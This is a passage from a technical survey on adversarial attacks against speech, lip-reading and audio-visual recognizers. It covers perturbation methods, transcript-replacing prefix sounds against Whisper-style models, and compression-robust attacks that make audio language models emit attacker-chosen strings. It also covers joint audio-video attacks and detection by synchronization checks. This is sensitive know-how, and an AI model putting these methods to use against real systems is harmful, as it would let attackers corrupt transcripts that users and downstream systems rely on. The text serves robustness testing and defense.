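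The attack made Lingvo, a recognizer with a sequence decoder, output the exact target on all 1,000 clips. Listeners who heard one clip at a time reported noise in 23% of the masked examples and 19% of the clean recordings, a difference that was not statistically significant. They reported noise in 66% of the examples from Carlini and Wagner's attack. When listeners compared a masked example with the original, they picked the original as more natural 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So some listeners could hear the changes in a close comparison, but the changes were hard to notice otherwise.

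Researchers still use both methods as reference points. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (2026), a paper on defending speech recognizers, describes the Carlini–Wagner and masking objectives in much the same form.

### What a room does to the attack

A room impulse response describes the echoes that reach a microphone, and convolving a recording with it simulates playing the recording in that room. When Qin and colleagues tested adversarial examples this way, the success rate of their own masked examples fell from 100% to zero, and Carlini and Wagner's examples also failed every time.

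The attack can account for room acoustics by simulating them during optimization. At each step, it passes the perturbed speech through a random simulated room and computes the gradient from the result. This technique, called expectation over transformation, favors perturbations that work across many rooms. After training on 1,000 simulated rooms, the attack produced the exact target 63% of the time in rooms it hadn't seen. Adding masking lowered this to 50%.

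Listeners reported noise in every room-robust example made without masking and in 83% of those made with it, compared with 6% of clean clips in the same study. The examples also did not fully work when played through a real loudspeaker. As of 2019, an attacker could make a perturbation nearly inaudible or robust to simulated echoes, but not both.

### One sound for any utterance

The attacks described so far require the attacker to have the speech in advance, but a universal perturbation works on recordings the attacker has never heard. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019) computed a perturbation that caused DeepSpeech to make errors when it was added to arbitrary speech. It also worked to a significant extent on a recognizer with a different design.

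Whisper is a better guide to current systems than DeepSpeech, which is long out of date, especially since Whisper-Flamingo is built on Whisper. Whisper handles ordinary noise well, but *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022) found it no more robust than earlier models against untargeted white-box attacks. Targeted attacks also succeeded on most inputs, though the multilingual versions were slightly more resistant.

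An attacker can also exploit the special token that Whisper's decoder produces to end a transcript. *Muting Whisper* (2024) describes a universal 0.64-second sound that triggers this token when placed before the speech, so that Whisper transcribes nothing.

In *GhostPrefix*, Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026) extended the idea to words chosen by the attacker. They computed sounds about a second long that play before the speech and leave it unchanged. One version inserts a phrase at the start of the transcript, and it worked for an average of 97.6% of test clips across 13 open speech models. The rest of the transcript mostly stayed the same, although in the Whisper models the equivalent of 10 to 21% of its words changed.

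Another version of the attack replaces the whole transcript. The sound makes the decoder output the attacker's sentence and then the end token, so the model stops before transcribing the real speech. The transcript matched the attacker's sentence exactly in 93.4% of tests, averaged over eight models with sequence decoders. CTC models don't stop early like this, and Liu and colleagues report no replacement results for them.

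They also trained the sounds with simulated rooms, filtering and noise, then played them through a loudspeaker in an office, a flat and a car. Phrase insertion succeeded 91.5% of the time and replacement 89.5%. Both rates are much higher than Qin and colleagues achieved, but the indoor setup was favourable to the attack. The loudspeaker stood 20 cm from the recording laptop for insertion and 10 cm for replacement, and each indoor test used only two speech clips. Listeners rated the sounds between 2.4 and 2.9 out of 5 for naturalness, against 4.1 for real environmental sounds. The experiments show that current recognizers can be attacked through the air, but they don't show that the attack works from across a room.

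A universal sound has to work on every clip, so it tests a recognizer less severely than a perturbation made for a single recording. *TransferBreaker* (2026) states this trade-off and chooses the stronger attack, a separate digital perturbation for each recording. A tester who wants to know the worst case should do the same, and add a universal attack if live speech is part of the threat.

An attacker may not need the exact model. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes an attack that alters speech features and turns them back into sound with a neural network. Examples computed on the small version of Whisper also caused errors in the tiny and large versions and in two CTC recognizers. People transcribed the altered speech with a word error rate of 5.47%, so it stayed intelligible, but they may still have heard the change.

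### Surviving compression

An uploaded video usually goes through lossy compression, which discards sound that people are unlikely to miss and can easily remove a faint perturbation. As with rooms, an attacker can include the compression in every optimization step, but compression has no useful gradient. The usual workaround is to run the real compressor when computing the transcript, but treat it as leaving the sound unchanged when computing the gradient. Carlini and Wagner used this method in 2018 to make perturbations that survive MP3 compression. The perturbations had to be about 15 dB louder, which makes their peak 5.6 times as large.

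In *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) encode the sound with EnCodec, a neural audio compressor, perturb the compressor's internal features and decode the result back into sound. During optimization, they also pass the decoded sound through Opus, a common format for calls and voice messages, at randomly chosen bitrates. The attack succeeded 85.5% of the time on average after Opus compression at moderate bitrates. A perturbation added directly to the waveform and optimized with the same compression never succeeded more than 26% of the time.

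The new perturbation probably survived compression better because 88.4% of its energy was below 4 kHz, where compressors keep most detail. The waveform version spread into higher frequencies, which compressors discard. The new perturbation also survived formats absent from its training, with success rates of up to 100% for MP3 and 84% for AAC. Roh and colleagues overlook Carlini and Wagner's MP3 result when they write that no earlier attack had been robust to compression.

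An attack counted as successful if a model that takes audio and answers in text included the attacker's chosen string in its answer, so 85.5% is not a success rate for transcription. Still, a tester who finds that compression removes a perturbation that wasn't designed to survive it can't assume that compression will also remove one that was.

### When the recognizer also sees clean lips

To attack the sound of a fused recognizer, the attacker runs the whole model on both streams, holds the video fixed and changes only the audio samples. If h stands for the audio features just before fusion, the gradient is

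∂loss/∂δ = (∂h/∂δ)ᵀ · ∂loss/∂h

The first factor describes how the perturbation changes the audio features and depends only on the audio encoder. The second describes how those features affect the transcript, and it also depends on the lip video because it passes through the fusion layers. The best perturbation for a clip can therefore change if the video changes, even if the sound stays the same.

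The perturbation also has to create enough evidence for the wrong word to outweigh the video's evidence for the right one. That should be easiest when the two words look alike on the lips. In "place blue at B 9 now", changing B to P doesn't contradict the video, but changing it to F does, because F brings the lower lip to the upper teeth. A targeted test should include both kinds of target, because using only look-alike words will make the clean video seem useless.

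The fusion design may give the attacker other options. In Whisper-Flamingo, the decoder state carries information from the sound and determines which video frames receive attention, so perturbing the sound could also disrupt how the recognizer uses the clean video. In the router-gated design of Lim and colleagues, a mismatch between sound and lips gives the video more weight, so a successful attack would have to change the transcribed words without creating too large a mismatch. Both points follow from the formulas rather than from measurements.

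Adding a second of adversarial sound before the speech without lengthening the video puts the two streams out of sync, which could cause errors by itself. A fair test would place the sound in an existing pause or add video frames of the same duration showing the lips at rest. It should also include a harmless sound of the same length, to separate the effect of the attack from the effect of the delay.

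It is an open question whether any of these attacks works when the lip video is unaltered. A search of preprints for AV-HuBERT by name found no attack that changes only its sound, so there is no word error rate to report. The search did not cover Auto-AVSR, Whisper-Flamingo or Llama-AVSR by name, so such attacks may exist for them. Ma and colleagues attacked speech recognizers that combine sound and lip video, but they altered both at once.

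### The nearest experiment: *SoundBreak*

*SoundBreak* comes closest in method, although its main results are on question answering, not transcription. It changes only the sound and computes the gradient through the whole audio-video-language model. It optimizes a single ten-second perturbation and repeats it over every clip.

The experiments compare six objectives and their combination. One objective lowers the probability of the correct answer, another pushes the audio encoder's output away from its clean value, and a third increases the model's attention to the sound. The table gives results for perturbations trained on VideoLLaMA2, the main model in the study. The first column of figures is the share of correct answers that became wrong on AVQA, a set of questions about everyday videos. The noise ratio is an SNR that ignores overall volume, and negative values mean the perturbation has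 more energy than the original sound. The last column shows how the same perturbations, added to speech, affected Whisper, which takes no video.

| Objective | Answers made wrong | Noise ratio | Rise in Whisper's WER (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the correct answer's probability | 10.3% | −11.5 dB | 97.2 |
| Change the audio encoder's output | 89.1% | −1.8 dB | 95.9 |
| Reduce attention to video | 18.7% | −1.0 dB | 10.0 |
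| Increase attention to sound | 56.2% | 0.3 dB | 4.7 |
| Randomize attention | 17.2% | 0.1 dB | 6.2 |
| Change the internal states | 15.1% | 0.6 dB | 3.6 |
| All six together | 96.0% | −6.2 dB | 49.1 |

Clean video didn't protect VideoLLaMA2 on these questions. Making the model attend more to the damaged sound worked better than making it attend less to the video, so the first objective may be worth trying on a fused speech recognizer. But the perturbations were loud, with amplitude limits from 0.3 to 1.0 on a scale where 1.0 is the largest possible amplitude. In the attack that reached 96%, the perturbation had about four times as much energy as the original sound. *SoundBreak* also reports success at low distortion, but those results come from weaker attacks in its table. The version published in July 2026 adds a fourth model and simulated room acoustics, and reports that the attacks remain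 effective under those acoustics.

The Whisper results don't fully support the claim in *SoundBreak* that the size of the distortion matters most. The attack that changed the encoder's output and the one that reduced attention to video had almost the same noise ratio, but the first raised Whisper's WER nearly ten times as much. The combined attack was noisier than either, yet it raised WER by an amount between the two. Something about the shape of the perturbation must therefore matter too.

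The low figure in the first row shows the risk of stopping early. With 20,000 training clips, the same objective made 1.9% of answers wrong after 200,000 optimization steps and 73.6% after 400,000. A tester who stopped at 200,000 would have called the model robust. An audio-only test on a fused recognizer should continue until more steps no longer raise the WER, and the report should include the curve of WER against steps.

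## Attacking the lip video

The gradient attacks used against sound, including FGSM and BIM, also work on video, where they change pixels instead of audio samples. But a lip-reading model uses movement across frames, and its input is only a small square that preprocessing crops from each frame. An attack that works on that square may fail when the attacker can change only the original video.

### Perturbations that change over time

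An LRW clip cropped to 88 by 88 pixels has 224,576 pixel values across 29 frames. Attacking each frame as a separate image would ignore how the encoder combines frames. Suppose a filter in the first layer measures how one pixel's brightness changes over five frames, with weights −1, −1, 0, 1 and 1. Adding 4 grey levels to the pixel in every frame changes the filter's output by 4 × (−1 − 1 + 0 + 1 + 1), which is zero. Subtracting 4 in the first two frames and adding 4 in the last two changes the output by 16, within the same limit of 4 grey levels per pixel.

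The filter slides along the clip, so each frame contributes to five overlapping windows, at a different position in each. A change that helps the attack in one window can work against it in the next, so the attack has to optimize all the frames together. Real encoders also have filters that respond to mouth shape, which means a pattern that stays the same in every frame can disrupt recognition too.

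Perturbations that change over time may be easier to see than static ones. With ε = 4, a pixel's perturbation can jump from −4 to +4 between consecutive frames, a flicker of 8 grey levels, and ε alone doesn't show whether this happens. A test report should give the perturbation's average frame-to-frame change alongside ε, and a perception test should play the clips at normal speed instead of showing stills.

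### From the full picture to the mouth crop

In *Is Lip Region-of-Interest Sufficient for Lipreading?*, Zhang, Wan and Pan (2022) cut the usual 96-by-96-pixel mouth square for AV-HuBERT from a 224-by-224-pixel image of the face, so the square covers 18% of the image. Perturbations to the rest of the face make an attack more visible but don't change the recognizer's input unless they move the facial landmarks used to position the crop.

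Converting the video to greyscale does little to weaken the attack. The usual formula adds 0.299 of the red value, 0.587 of the green and 0.114 of the blue, so raising all three by 4 raises the grey value by 4. Raising only the blue by 4 raises the grey value by less than half a level, which rounding can erase. Signed gradient steps change all three colors equally, because the weights are all positive and give the gradient the same sign in each color.

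Resizing can weaken the attack much more, depending on how large the mouth is in the original video. Suppose the mouth region is 48 pixels wide and the software enlarges it to 96 by copying each pixel into a two-by-two block. Suppose also that the loss gradients at one pixel's four copies are 3, −2, 1 and −1, in units of 0.0001. An attacker who edits the enlarged crop can change each copy in whichever direction raises the loss, for an estimated rise of 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7 units per grey level. Editing the original pixel changes all four copies by the same amount, so the estimated rise is only 3 − 2 + 1 − 1 = 1 unit.

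If the mouth region is 192 pixels wide and the software averages blocks of four pixels, the attacker can change all four equally, and the full change reaches the crop. Attacking through the full video should therefore be easier for close-ups than for distant speakers. These numbers are only illustrative, because real software interpolates more smoothly.

Alignment also moves the picture by fractions of a pixel. A half-pixel shift averages neighbouring pixels, so adjacent changes of +4 and −4 cancel, but two adjacent changes of +4 remain. An attacker can prepare for this by optimizing the changes over small random shifts, as audio attacks optimize over simulated rooms.

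Normalization, which subtracts a mean from each pixel and divides by a standard deviation, mainly affects how to read a published perturbation budget, ε. If the standard deviation is 0.2 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 (an invented value), an ε of 0.1 after normalization equals 0.02 of the pixel range, or 5.1 grey levels. A reader who overlooked the normalization would take it for a tenth of the range, or 25.5 grey levels. Stating ε in grey levels avoids this confusion.

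To attack the full video, a tester can run the face detector on the original clip, save the alignment for each frame and hold it fixed. Each crop pixel is a weighted average of pixels in the full frame, and a differentiable image library such as Kornia can backpropagate the gradient through that average. After the optimization, the tester rounds the pixel values to whole grey levels, saves the video and reruns the whole pipeline from face detection onwards. This final run is the one to report, because the perturbation may have moved the landmarks. Scoring the crop, the uncompressed video and the compressed upload separately shows where an attack fails.

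### Removing the crop or widening it

An attacker with access to the full video can also target the face detector. Yang, Wiliem and colleagues fooled then-recent detectors in *Using LIP to Gloss Over Faces in Single-Stage Face Detection Networks* (2017). Standard attacks worked poorly on pictures with several faces because the perturbations for different faces disrupted one another. Yang and colleagues confined each perturbation to the area of the image that most influences the detector's decision about that face. This often worked 2 to 10 times as well as existing methods. The "LIP" in the title stands for "localized instance perturbation" and is unrelated to lip reading.

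If the software detects no face, it can't crop the mouth, and a lip-reading model has nothing to transcribe. A recognizer that also uses sound may lose much less accuracy. During the AV-HuBERT pretraining that Zhang, Wan and Pan describe, the model receives both streams half the time and sound alone or video alone a quarter of the time each, with the missing features set to zero. This prepares it to work without video, but the training includes no video optimized by an attacker. I expect misleading video to do more harm than missing video, though this is an inference from the training method, and the result may depend on how the software handles a failed detection.

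Some models use the entire face, which gives an attacker more places to put a perturbation. Zhang, Wan and Pan resized the whole face image to 96 by 96 pixels and trained AV-HuBERT on that instead of the mouth crop. The video-only WER on LRS3 fell from 40.3% to 33.8%. In a smaller experiment, they masked parts of the face during training:

| Visible part of the face image | Video-only WER |
|---|---|
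| Whole face | 42.5% |
| Top 30% masked | 42.7% |
| Bottom 25% masked as well | 44.1% |
| Left and right sides masked as well | 47.6% |

The eyes contributed almost nothing, while the neck and sides helped. Zhang, Wan and Pan also mapped the gradients for an example face. The gradients were concentrated on the mouth in a model without pretraining, but spread over the face and neck in the pretrained model. An attacker follows the same kind of gradient, so a collar or a cheek might be a useful target in a whole-face model. Cropping the video tightly to the mouth would remove most of these extra targets. Zhang, Wan and Pan did not test an attack, and their map shows only where small changes matter most.

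### FATALRead

In 2022, Anup Kumar Gupta, Puneet Gupta and Esa Rahtu published FATALRead, an attack on lip-reading models for LRW's 500-word classification task. They argue that lip reading is harder to attack than image classification because the model uses information across time, and harder than other video classification because the relevant region is smaller. They used published code and pretrained models, and the attack's loss uses the model's scores for each word, which suggests a white-box setting.

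They report that the attack fooled state-of-the-art models, that a loss on raw scores worked better than one on probabilities, and that the perturbations got past well-known defenses that transform the input. They believed they were the first to fool lip-reading models at word recognition, though there may have been earlier attacks on sentence recognition. The abstract supports the conclusion that an attacker can fool word-level lip reading, but it gives no success rate or distortion for any of these results, so a tester can't learn from it how small a perturbation is enough. The code is public, so a tester can measure that on a current model.

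Any measurement of an attack's effect should be reported with the model's accuracy on clean video. The baseline in *LipGen* (2025) classifies 92.4% of the 25,000 LRW test clips correctly, so it gets about 1,900 wrong without any attack. If an attack lowered its accuracy to 80%, the error rate would be 20%, but the attack would account for only 12.4 percentage points of that. Turning the speaker's head can lower accuracy about as much. In the *LipGen* experiments, a model trained only on LRW scored 80.5% on the test set after artificial head rotations of 15° to 60° were applied.

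A tester should also look at which wrong words the model chooses. "Million" and "billion" look the same on the lips, so a tiny change to the video may be enough to swap them. An untargeted attack that mostly produces such swaps is weaker evidence that the model is vulnerable than one that turns "million" into "football", even if their success rates are equal.

The result on input transformations is plausible because a transformation can add noise to a perturbation without reducing its average size. Suppose a defense reduces the picture from 256 grey levels to 16, spaced 17 apart. A pixel of 100 becomes 102, and so does a perturbed pixel of 104, so the change disappears. But a pixel of 108 becomes 102 while a perturbed pixel of 112 becomes 119, so a change of 4 grows to 17. If pixel values are evenly spread, a change of 4 crosses a rounding boundary 4 times in 17, so the average change after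 rounding is still 4.

### Why raw scores can give a better gradient

Logits are the raw scores that a word classifier's softmax turns into probabilities. Once the model is very confident, even a large change in the logits barely affects the probabilities, so a loss based on probabilities gives the attacker almost no gradient.

For simplicity, suppose only two words matter and the correct word's logit is higher than the other's by d. The correct word's probability is then p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). The last three columns show how strongly a small change in d affects each possible loss, ignoring signs.

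| Lead d | Probability p | Loss on probability: p(1 − p) | Cross-entropy: 1 − p | Loss on logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 0.119 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.999999998 | 0.000000002 | 0.000000002 | 1 |

At a lead of 10, the logit loss gives a gradient about 22,000 times as large as either of the other losses. At a lead of 20, the 32-bit arithmetic that many models use rounds p to exactly 1. The part of the gradient that would lower the correct word's score then becomes zero, and only a very small gradient on the wrong word's score remains.

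The size of the gradient matters most when the attack balances fooling the model against keeping the perturbation small, as Carlini and Wagner's audio attack does by weighting the two goals with a constant c. With a loss on probabilities, a c large enough to make progress when the correct word's logit leads by 10 is about 5,500 times too large when the two words' logits are equal. With a logit loss, the same c can work throughout. Once the wrong word is ahead, the attack can also stop increasing its lead and use the remaining steps to shrink the perturbation.

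FGSM and BIM use only the sign of the gradient, so small values affect them less, unless rounding turns those values into zeros. The benefit of using logits should therefore depend on the optimizer, and the gain reported for FATALRead may not apply to every attack.

Targeted attacks that use cross-entropy mostly avoid vanishing gradients. Their loss is −log p(target), and its gradient with respect to the target's logit has size 1 − p(target), which is close to 1 when the model is confident in another word. A tester who runs only an untargeted cross-entropy attack could mistake a vanishing gradient for robustness. Running a targeted attack or using a logit loss is a quick way to check for this.

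### Sentences instead of words

*LipNet* (Assael, Shillingford et al., 2016) introduced sentence-level lip reading when deep models only classified words. An attack on LipNet can use the CTC loss, as Carlini and Wagner's attack on sound does, and pass the gradient back to the pixels. The attacker can use the whole clip, including frames where the speaker is saying a different word.

The vanishing gradient occurs here too. In each frame, the gradient of the CTC loss with respect to a symbol's logit equals the probability the network gives that symbol minus the symbol's probability given the transcript. If the network is confident and right, both probabilities are close to 1 for the same symbol, so the gradient is close to zero. With a false target sentence, the two probabilities differ wherever the target differs from the true sentence, so the gradient is large in the parts the attacker needs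 to change.

Changing the digit in a GRID command may require altering more than the frames in which it is spoken. A 75-frame clip contains six words, so the digit takes up about 12 frames, or about 93,000 pixel values. Restricting the attack to those frames would leave most of the video untouched, but the frames on either side would still carry evidence for the real digit, because the lips start moving towards a sound before the speaker makes it. A fair comparison would use the same ε for an attack on the digit's own frames and an attack on the whole clip.

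For models with a sequence decoder, the attacker can apply a logit loss to each token. One wrong token can then alter later ones, so a test should count how many words change outside the target position. This count matters more for lip reading than for sound, because lip-reading models rely heavily on which words are likely and may turn one forced error into a different sentence.

### Attacks borrowed from general video classifiers

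Researchers have attacked general video classifiers without making a separate full-video perturbation for every clip. *Image Privacy Protection* (2024), a survey, cites a black-box attack on video recognition. Gupta, Gupta and Rahtu cite attacks that change only a few frames, append frames to a clip as a universal attack, put a pattern around the border, or make the video flicker in a way that works through a real camera. These attacks were designed for tasks such as recognizing actions, so their success rates are weak evidence of how well they would work against lip reading. The mouth-crop pipeline would affect each one differently.

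Cropping removes a border pattern, so the pattern should fail completely unless it disturbs the face detector. Appended frames must contain a detectable face, and a recognizer that accepts exactly 29 frames may cut them off. Appending frames is more promising against sentence models, which accept clips of different lengths.

An attack that changes only a few frames could fool a word classifier but may be less effective against AV-HuBERT. Zhang, Wan and Pan describe pretraining that masks 80% of the video, replacing each masked stretch with another segment of the same video. The model learns to infer the missing speech from the remaining frames and any available sound. It therefore trains on wrong mouth movements, though not on ones chosen by an attacker.

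A black-box attacker who can see the recognizer's scores can estimate the gradient by changing one value at a time, but this takes more than 224,000 queries per estimate for an LRW crop. Changing 8-by-8 pixel blocks together reduces that to 3,509. The pattern is coarser and probably weaker at the same ε, but it should survive resizing and alignment better. Because the number of queries varies so much, any report of a black-box test should include it.

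A flickering lamp is the simplest physical attack to analyze. If it brightens or darkens the whole mouth evenly, the attacker controls one value per frame, or 29 values for an LRW clip. The flicker reaches the encoder if the recognizer subtracts a fixed mean, but subtracting each frame's own mean removes an even change. Real light falls unevenly on a face, so some of the effect would remain even then.

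A sticker near the mouth is limited by its area instead of by ε. One that covers 20 by 20 pixels of the 88-by-88 crop takes up about 5% of each frame, and its pixels can take any value the printer and lighting allow. Its pattern can't change over time, but it moves with the skin, so it can affect motion filters as well as shape filters. An attacker who plays a video on a screen in front of the camera controls every frame, but this introduces glare, blur and a mismatch between the screen's refresh rate and the camera's frame rate. A tester should also try a plain sticker, an unmodified replay or an ordinary flickering lamp, because any of these could cause errors without an optimized pattern.

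### Making private video harder to lip-read

The same perturbations could protect people from unwanted lip reading. Oghbaie and colleagues list surveillance footage and forensic video analysis among the uses of lip reading, and someone who publishes a silent video may not want software to recover the conversation. *Image Privacy Protection* cites methods that edit facial video to hide a person's pulse, and Yang and colleagues suggest that fooling face detectors could stop companies from collecting images of people's faces. Neither approach prevents a model from reading lips once it has a usable crop of the mouth.

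Protecting a video from lip reading is harder than attacking a recognizer. An attacker needs to fool one recognizer once, but a published video has to resist models its owner has never seen, including future ones. Lip reading has improved quickly. The video-only word error rates on LRS3 that Zhang, Wan and Pan list range from 68.8% down to 33.6%, and Auto-AVSR has since reached 19.1%. A perturbation computed against an older model might not affect newer ones, and the owner can't update copies that other people have saved.

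A test of such protection should therefore use models that were not used to compute the perturbation, including at least one trained on protected videos. It should start from the compressed file that viewers download, and it should also include a video with the mouth blurred or covered. Viewers will easily notice that change, but it removes information instead of disguising it and also works against human lip readers.

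## Attacking both streams, and the synchronization check

An attacker who changes only the sound or only the lip video leaves the recognizer with correct evidence from the other stream, but someone who uploads a video can change both. Ma and colleagues ran joint attacks on two fused recognizers, one that classifies LRW words and one that transcribes GRID commands. They also proposed detecting the attacks by checking whether the sound and the lip movements still match.

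### One loss, two gradients

A joint attack runs the recognizer on both streams, computes a single loss and traces it back to the audio samples and the pixels. Each stream then takes its own signed step:

sound ← sound + α_A · sign(∂loss/∂sound)

video ← video + α_V · sign(∂loss/∂video)

The attack uses different step sizes, α_A and α_V, and different budgets, ε_A and ε_V, because audio samples and pixels have no common unit. It recomputes both gradients after every step, so each perturbation's update depends on the other's current value.

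Computing the sound and video perturbations separately can make them less effective. In a hypothetical example, a speaker says "police" to a recognizer that multiplies the probabilities from its two streams. The attacker first pushes the sound towards "people" and the video towards "family", then tries pushing both towards "people".

| Word | Sound | Video, separate attack | Product | Video, joint attack | Product |
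|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| police | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| people | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| family | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The separate attack changes the top-ranked word in each stream, but the recognizer still outputs "police" because it ranks second in both. The joint attack succeeds with equally strong perturbations. A tester who combines a ready-made audio perturbation with a ready-made video one may therefore underestimate what an attacker can do with both streams.

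A joint attack can also get most of its effect from one stream. For small changes, the loss rises by about ε_A·Σ|g_A| + ε_V·Σ|g_V|, where g_A and g_V are the gradients for the audio samples and the pixels. An LRW clip has 18,560 audio samples and, after cropping to 88 by 88, 224,576 pixel values. With budgets of 256 for the sound and 4 for the video, the two terms are equal only if the average |g_V| is 5.3 times the average |g_A|, which is not guaranteed. Recording both sums at each step takes almost no extra computation and gives a first indication of which stream the attack depends on.

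### Single words on LRW

Ma and colleagues gave the attacker the recognizer's parameters. The attack budgets were 256, 512 and 1,024 for the sound and 4, 8 and 16 grey levels for the video. The paper's demonstration page, *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, has sample clips for all nine pairs of budgets alongside the originals, so a tester can judge how noticeable the changes are.

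The recognizer identified 97.20% of the words in clean clips. FGSM, which takes one step, reduced this to between 10.40% and 38.27%, depending on the budgets. BIM, which takes several smaller steps, reduced it to 0.07% or less. The paper's text gives 7% for BIM, but its table supports the lower figure.

BIM reduced the recognizer's accuracy to 0.07%, below the 0.2% expected from choosing among the 500 words at random. If the test covered all 25,000 LRW test clips, that is about 18 correct answers. An attack that only destroyed the speech would tend to leave accuracy near chance, but this one steered the output away from the correct word. A tester who used only FGSM could have reported that the recognizer still got more than a third of the words right under attack at one perturbation budget.

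### Whole commands on GRID

On GRID, Ma and colleagues tried to make the recognizer produce a chosen command. A partly targeted attack, with a target such as "bin blue at A zero please", succeeded if the transcript had a word error rate (WER) of at most 50% against the target. For a six-word transcript, that means at least three words in the right place. A fully targeted attack had to produce the whole sentence, such as "lay red at C eight soon".

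Partly targeted attacks succeeded between 42% and 100% of the time, depending on the budgets, and fully targeted attacks between 2% and 77%. Fully targeted attacks are harder because a single wrong word makes them fail. Suppose an attack gets each word of a six-word sentence right 52% of the time, independently of the others. It would get at least three words right about 69% of the time, but all six only 2% of the time. To get all six right 77% of the time, it would need to get each word right about 96% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, but the example shows how an attack can often get at least half the words right and still rarely produce the whole sentence.

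The letter is probably the hardest word to force, because it has the most alternatives and context doesn't make any of them more likely. A fully targeted attack may therefore get every word right except the letter. That matters little if the attacker only wants to spoil a transcript, but a great deal if the goal is to send a robot to the wrong square.

Under the looser measure, the attacker can also get credit for words the speaker said. The spoken command "bin blue at F 2 now" already contains three of the six words in the target "bin blue at A zero please", so a perfect transcript of the clean recording would count as a success. A partly targeted test should report the success rate with no perturbation, or count only the words where the target and the spoken command differ.

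Even with both streams under attack, the best success rate for exact sentences was 77%, while Carlini and Wagner reached 100% against DeepSpeech by changing only the sound. This difference doesn't show that adding video made the recognizer more robust, because the models and data differ and BIM may stop after only a few steps.

### Comparing the audio and video budgets

The LRW results for BIM leave almost no room to compare how much each stream matters. The comparison would involve raising one stream's budget while holding the other's fixed, then doing the reverse, and seeing which change lowers accuracy more. But accuracy is already at or below 0.07% with the smallest pair of budgets, so quadrupling either budget can lower it by at most 0.07 percentage points. Only smaller budgets could separate the effects. FGSM leaves more room, with a difference of about 28 points between its best and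 worst results.

BIM changes each audio sample by at most 64 per step and takes five steps when the video budget is 4, so no sample can move by more than 320, even if the audio budget allows more. The rows for audio budgets of 512 and 1,024 match at that video budget because the two attacks are identical, so comparing them doesn't test whether a louder perturbation would help.

Five steps is what a common rule for BIM gives, under which the number of steps is the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. If the same rule sets the steps for the other video budgets, the largest possible change to an audio sample is:

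| Video budget | Steps | Audio budget 256 | Audio budget 512 | Audio budget 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 256 | 320 | 320 |
| 8 | 10 | 256 | 512 | 640 |
| 16 | 20 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |

Raising the video budget from 4 to 8 would then allow larger pixel changes, double the number of steps for both streams, and, at the two larger audio budgets, allow a louder perturbation. Any of these could explain an improvement from one column of budgets to the next. A fair comparison would fix the number of steps and set each stream's step size in proportion to its own budget.

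Ma and colleagues always changed both streams, so neither comparison shows how much a clean stream would help. To measure that, a tester would have to repeat the attack with one budget set to zero and choose the number of steps separately, because the rule above gives zero steps when the video budget is zero.

### How SyncNet scores a clip

To detect the attacks, Ma and colleagues used the confidence score of SyncNet, a network Chung and Zisserman built in *Out of time* to correct television broadcasts whose sound and picture are out of sync. SyncNet turns 0.2 seconds of sound into one vector of 256 numbers and five greyscale frames of the mouth into another, without transcribing the speech. Training brings the two vectors close together when the sound and frames match and pushes them apart when they don't.

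If d is the distance between the vectors, a genuine pair contributes d² to the loss and a false pair contributes

max(margin − d, 0)²

A false pair stops contributing to the loss once its distance exceeds the margin. Chung and Zisserman made the false pairs by shifting the sound by up to two seconds within the same clip. Taking sound from another clip would have let the network learn to match voices to faces instead of sounds to mouth movements. They trained on about 600 hours of BBC news and needed no transcripts or other labels, because broadcast sound and video are usually synchronized.

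To score a clip, SyncNet compares each group of five frames with the sound at every offset within one second in either direction. It averages the distances for each offset over the clip. In a normal recording, one offset has a much smaller distance than the rest. The confidence score measures how far that offset stands out:

confidence = median distance − smallest distance

Here is an invented example with seven offsets:

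| Clip | Distances at the seven offsets | Median | Smallest | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 13.0, 12.5, 13.5, 6.5, 12.8, 13.2, 13.0 | 13.0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Attacked | 12.7, 12.4, 13.1, 10.0, 12.6, 12.9, 12.8 | 12.7 | 10.0 | 2.7 |

The confidence score depends on how well the streams match at the best offset, wherever that offset is, so a check that uses only the confidence can miss a delay. Chung and Zisserman's example plots have a confidence of about 6 to 7 when the sound matches the lips, including one in which the sound runs ahead of the video. *On the Audio visual Synchronization for Lip to Speech Synthesis* (Niu, 2023) reports a confidence of 5.59 for a speaker whose sound and video were 200 to 250 milliseconds apart, compared with 5.89 for a speaker in GRID, where most clips were within 40 milliseconds. An attack that inserts a short sound before the speech and shifts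 everything after it might keep a high score too, so a detector should also check whether the best offset is close to zero.

Ma and colleagues expected a perturbation to lower the confidence because it adds noise unrelated to the match between voice and lips. The noise moves SyncNet's audio and video vectors. At the correct offset, the vectors were unusually close, so almost any movement increases the distance between them. At the other offsets they were already far apart, so the median distance changes less.

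This reasoning doesn't depend on what the false transcript means. If an attack turns "blue" into "red", the altered file still sounds like "blue" to a person, and the lips still form "blue". SyncNet can detect the noise, but it can't tell that the transcript is wrong because it has no access to it. Some attacks do try to make the streams disagree, such as the modality misalignment attack that Zhang and colleagues describe, which is meant to fool a model that recognizes events. A synchronization check might work better against such an attack, although a mismatch inside one model doesn't necessarily produce a large distance in another.

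### What the detector catches

A detector of this kind flags every clip whose confidence falls below a threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) measures its quality across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen clean clip scores higher than a randomly chosen attacked one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On LRW, the AUC ranged from 0.77 to 0.99, depending on the attack and its budgets. Stronger attacks with smaller distortion were the hardest to detect.

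That is to be expected if the score responds to noise. FGSM changes every audio sample by the full budget, but BIM doesn't have to. With an audio budget of 1,024 and a video budget of 4, FGSM moves the samples by 1,024, while the limit on BIM's steps keeps it to 320 at most, so BIM's perturbation is at least 10 dB quieter. BIM, the most damaging attack, therefore gives the detector the least noise to respond to. Since BIM left almost no correct answers on LRW even at the smallest budgets, an attacker could probably reduce the distortion further and still succeed.

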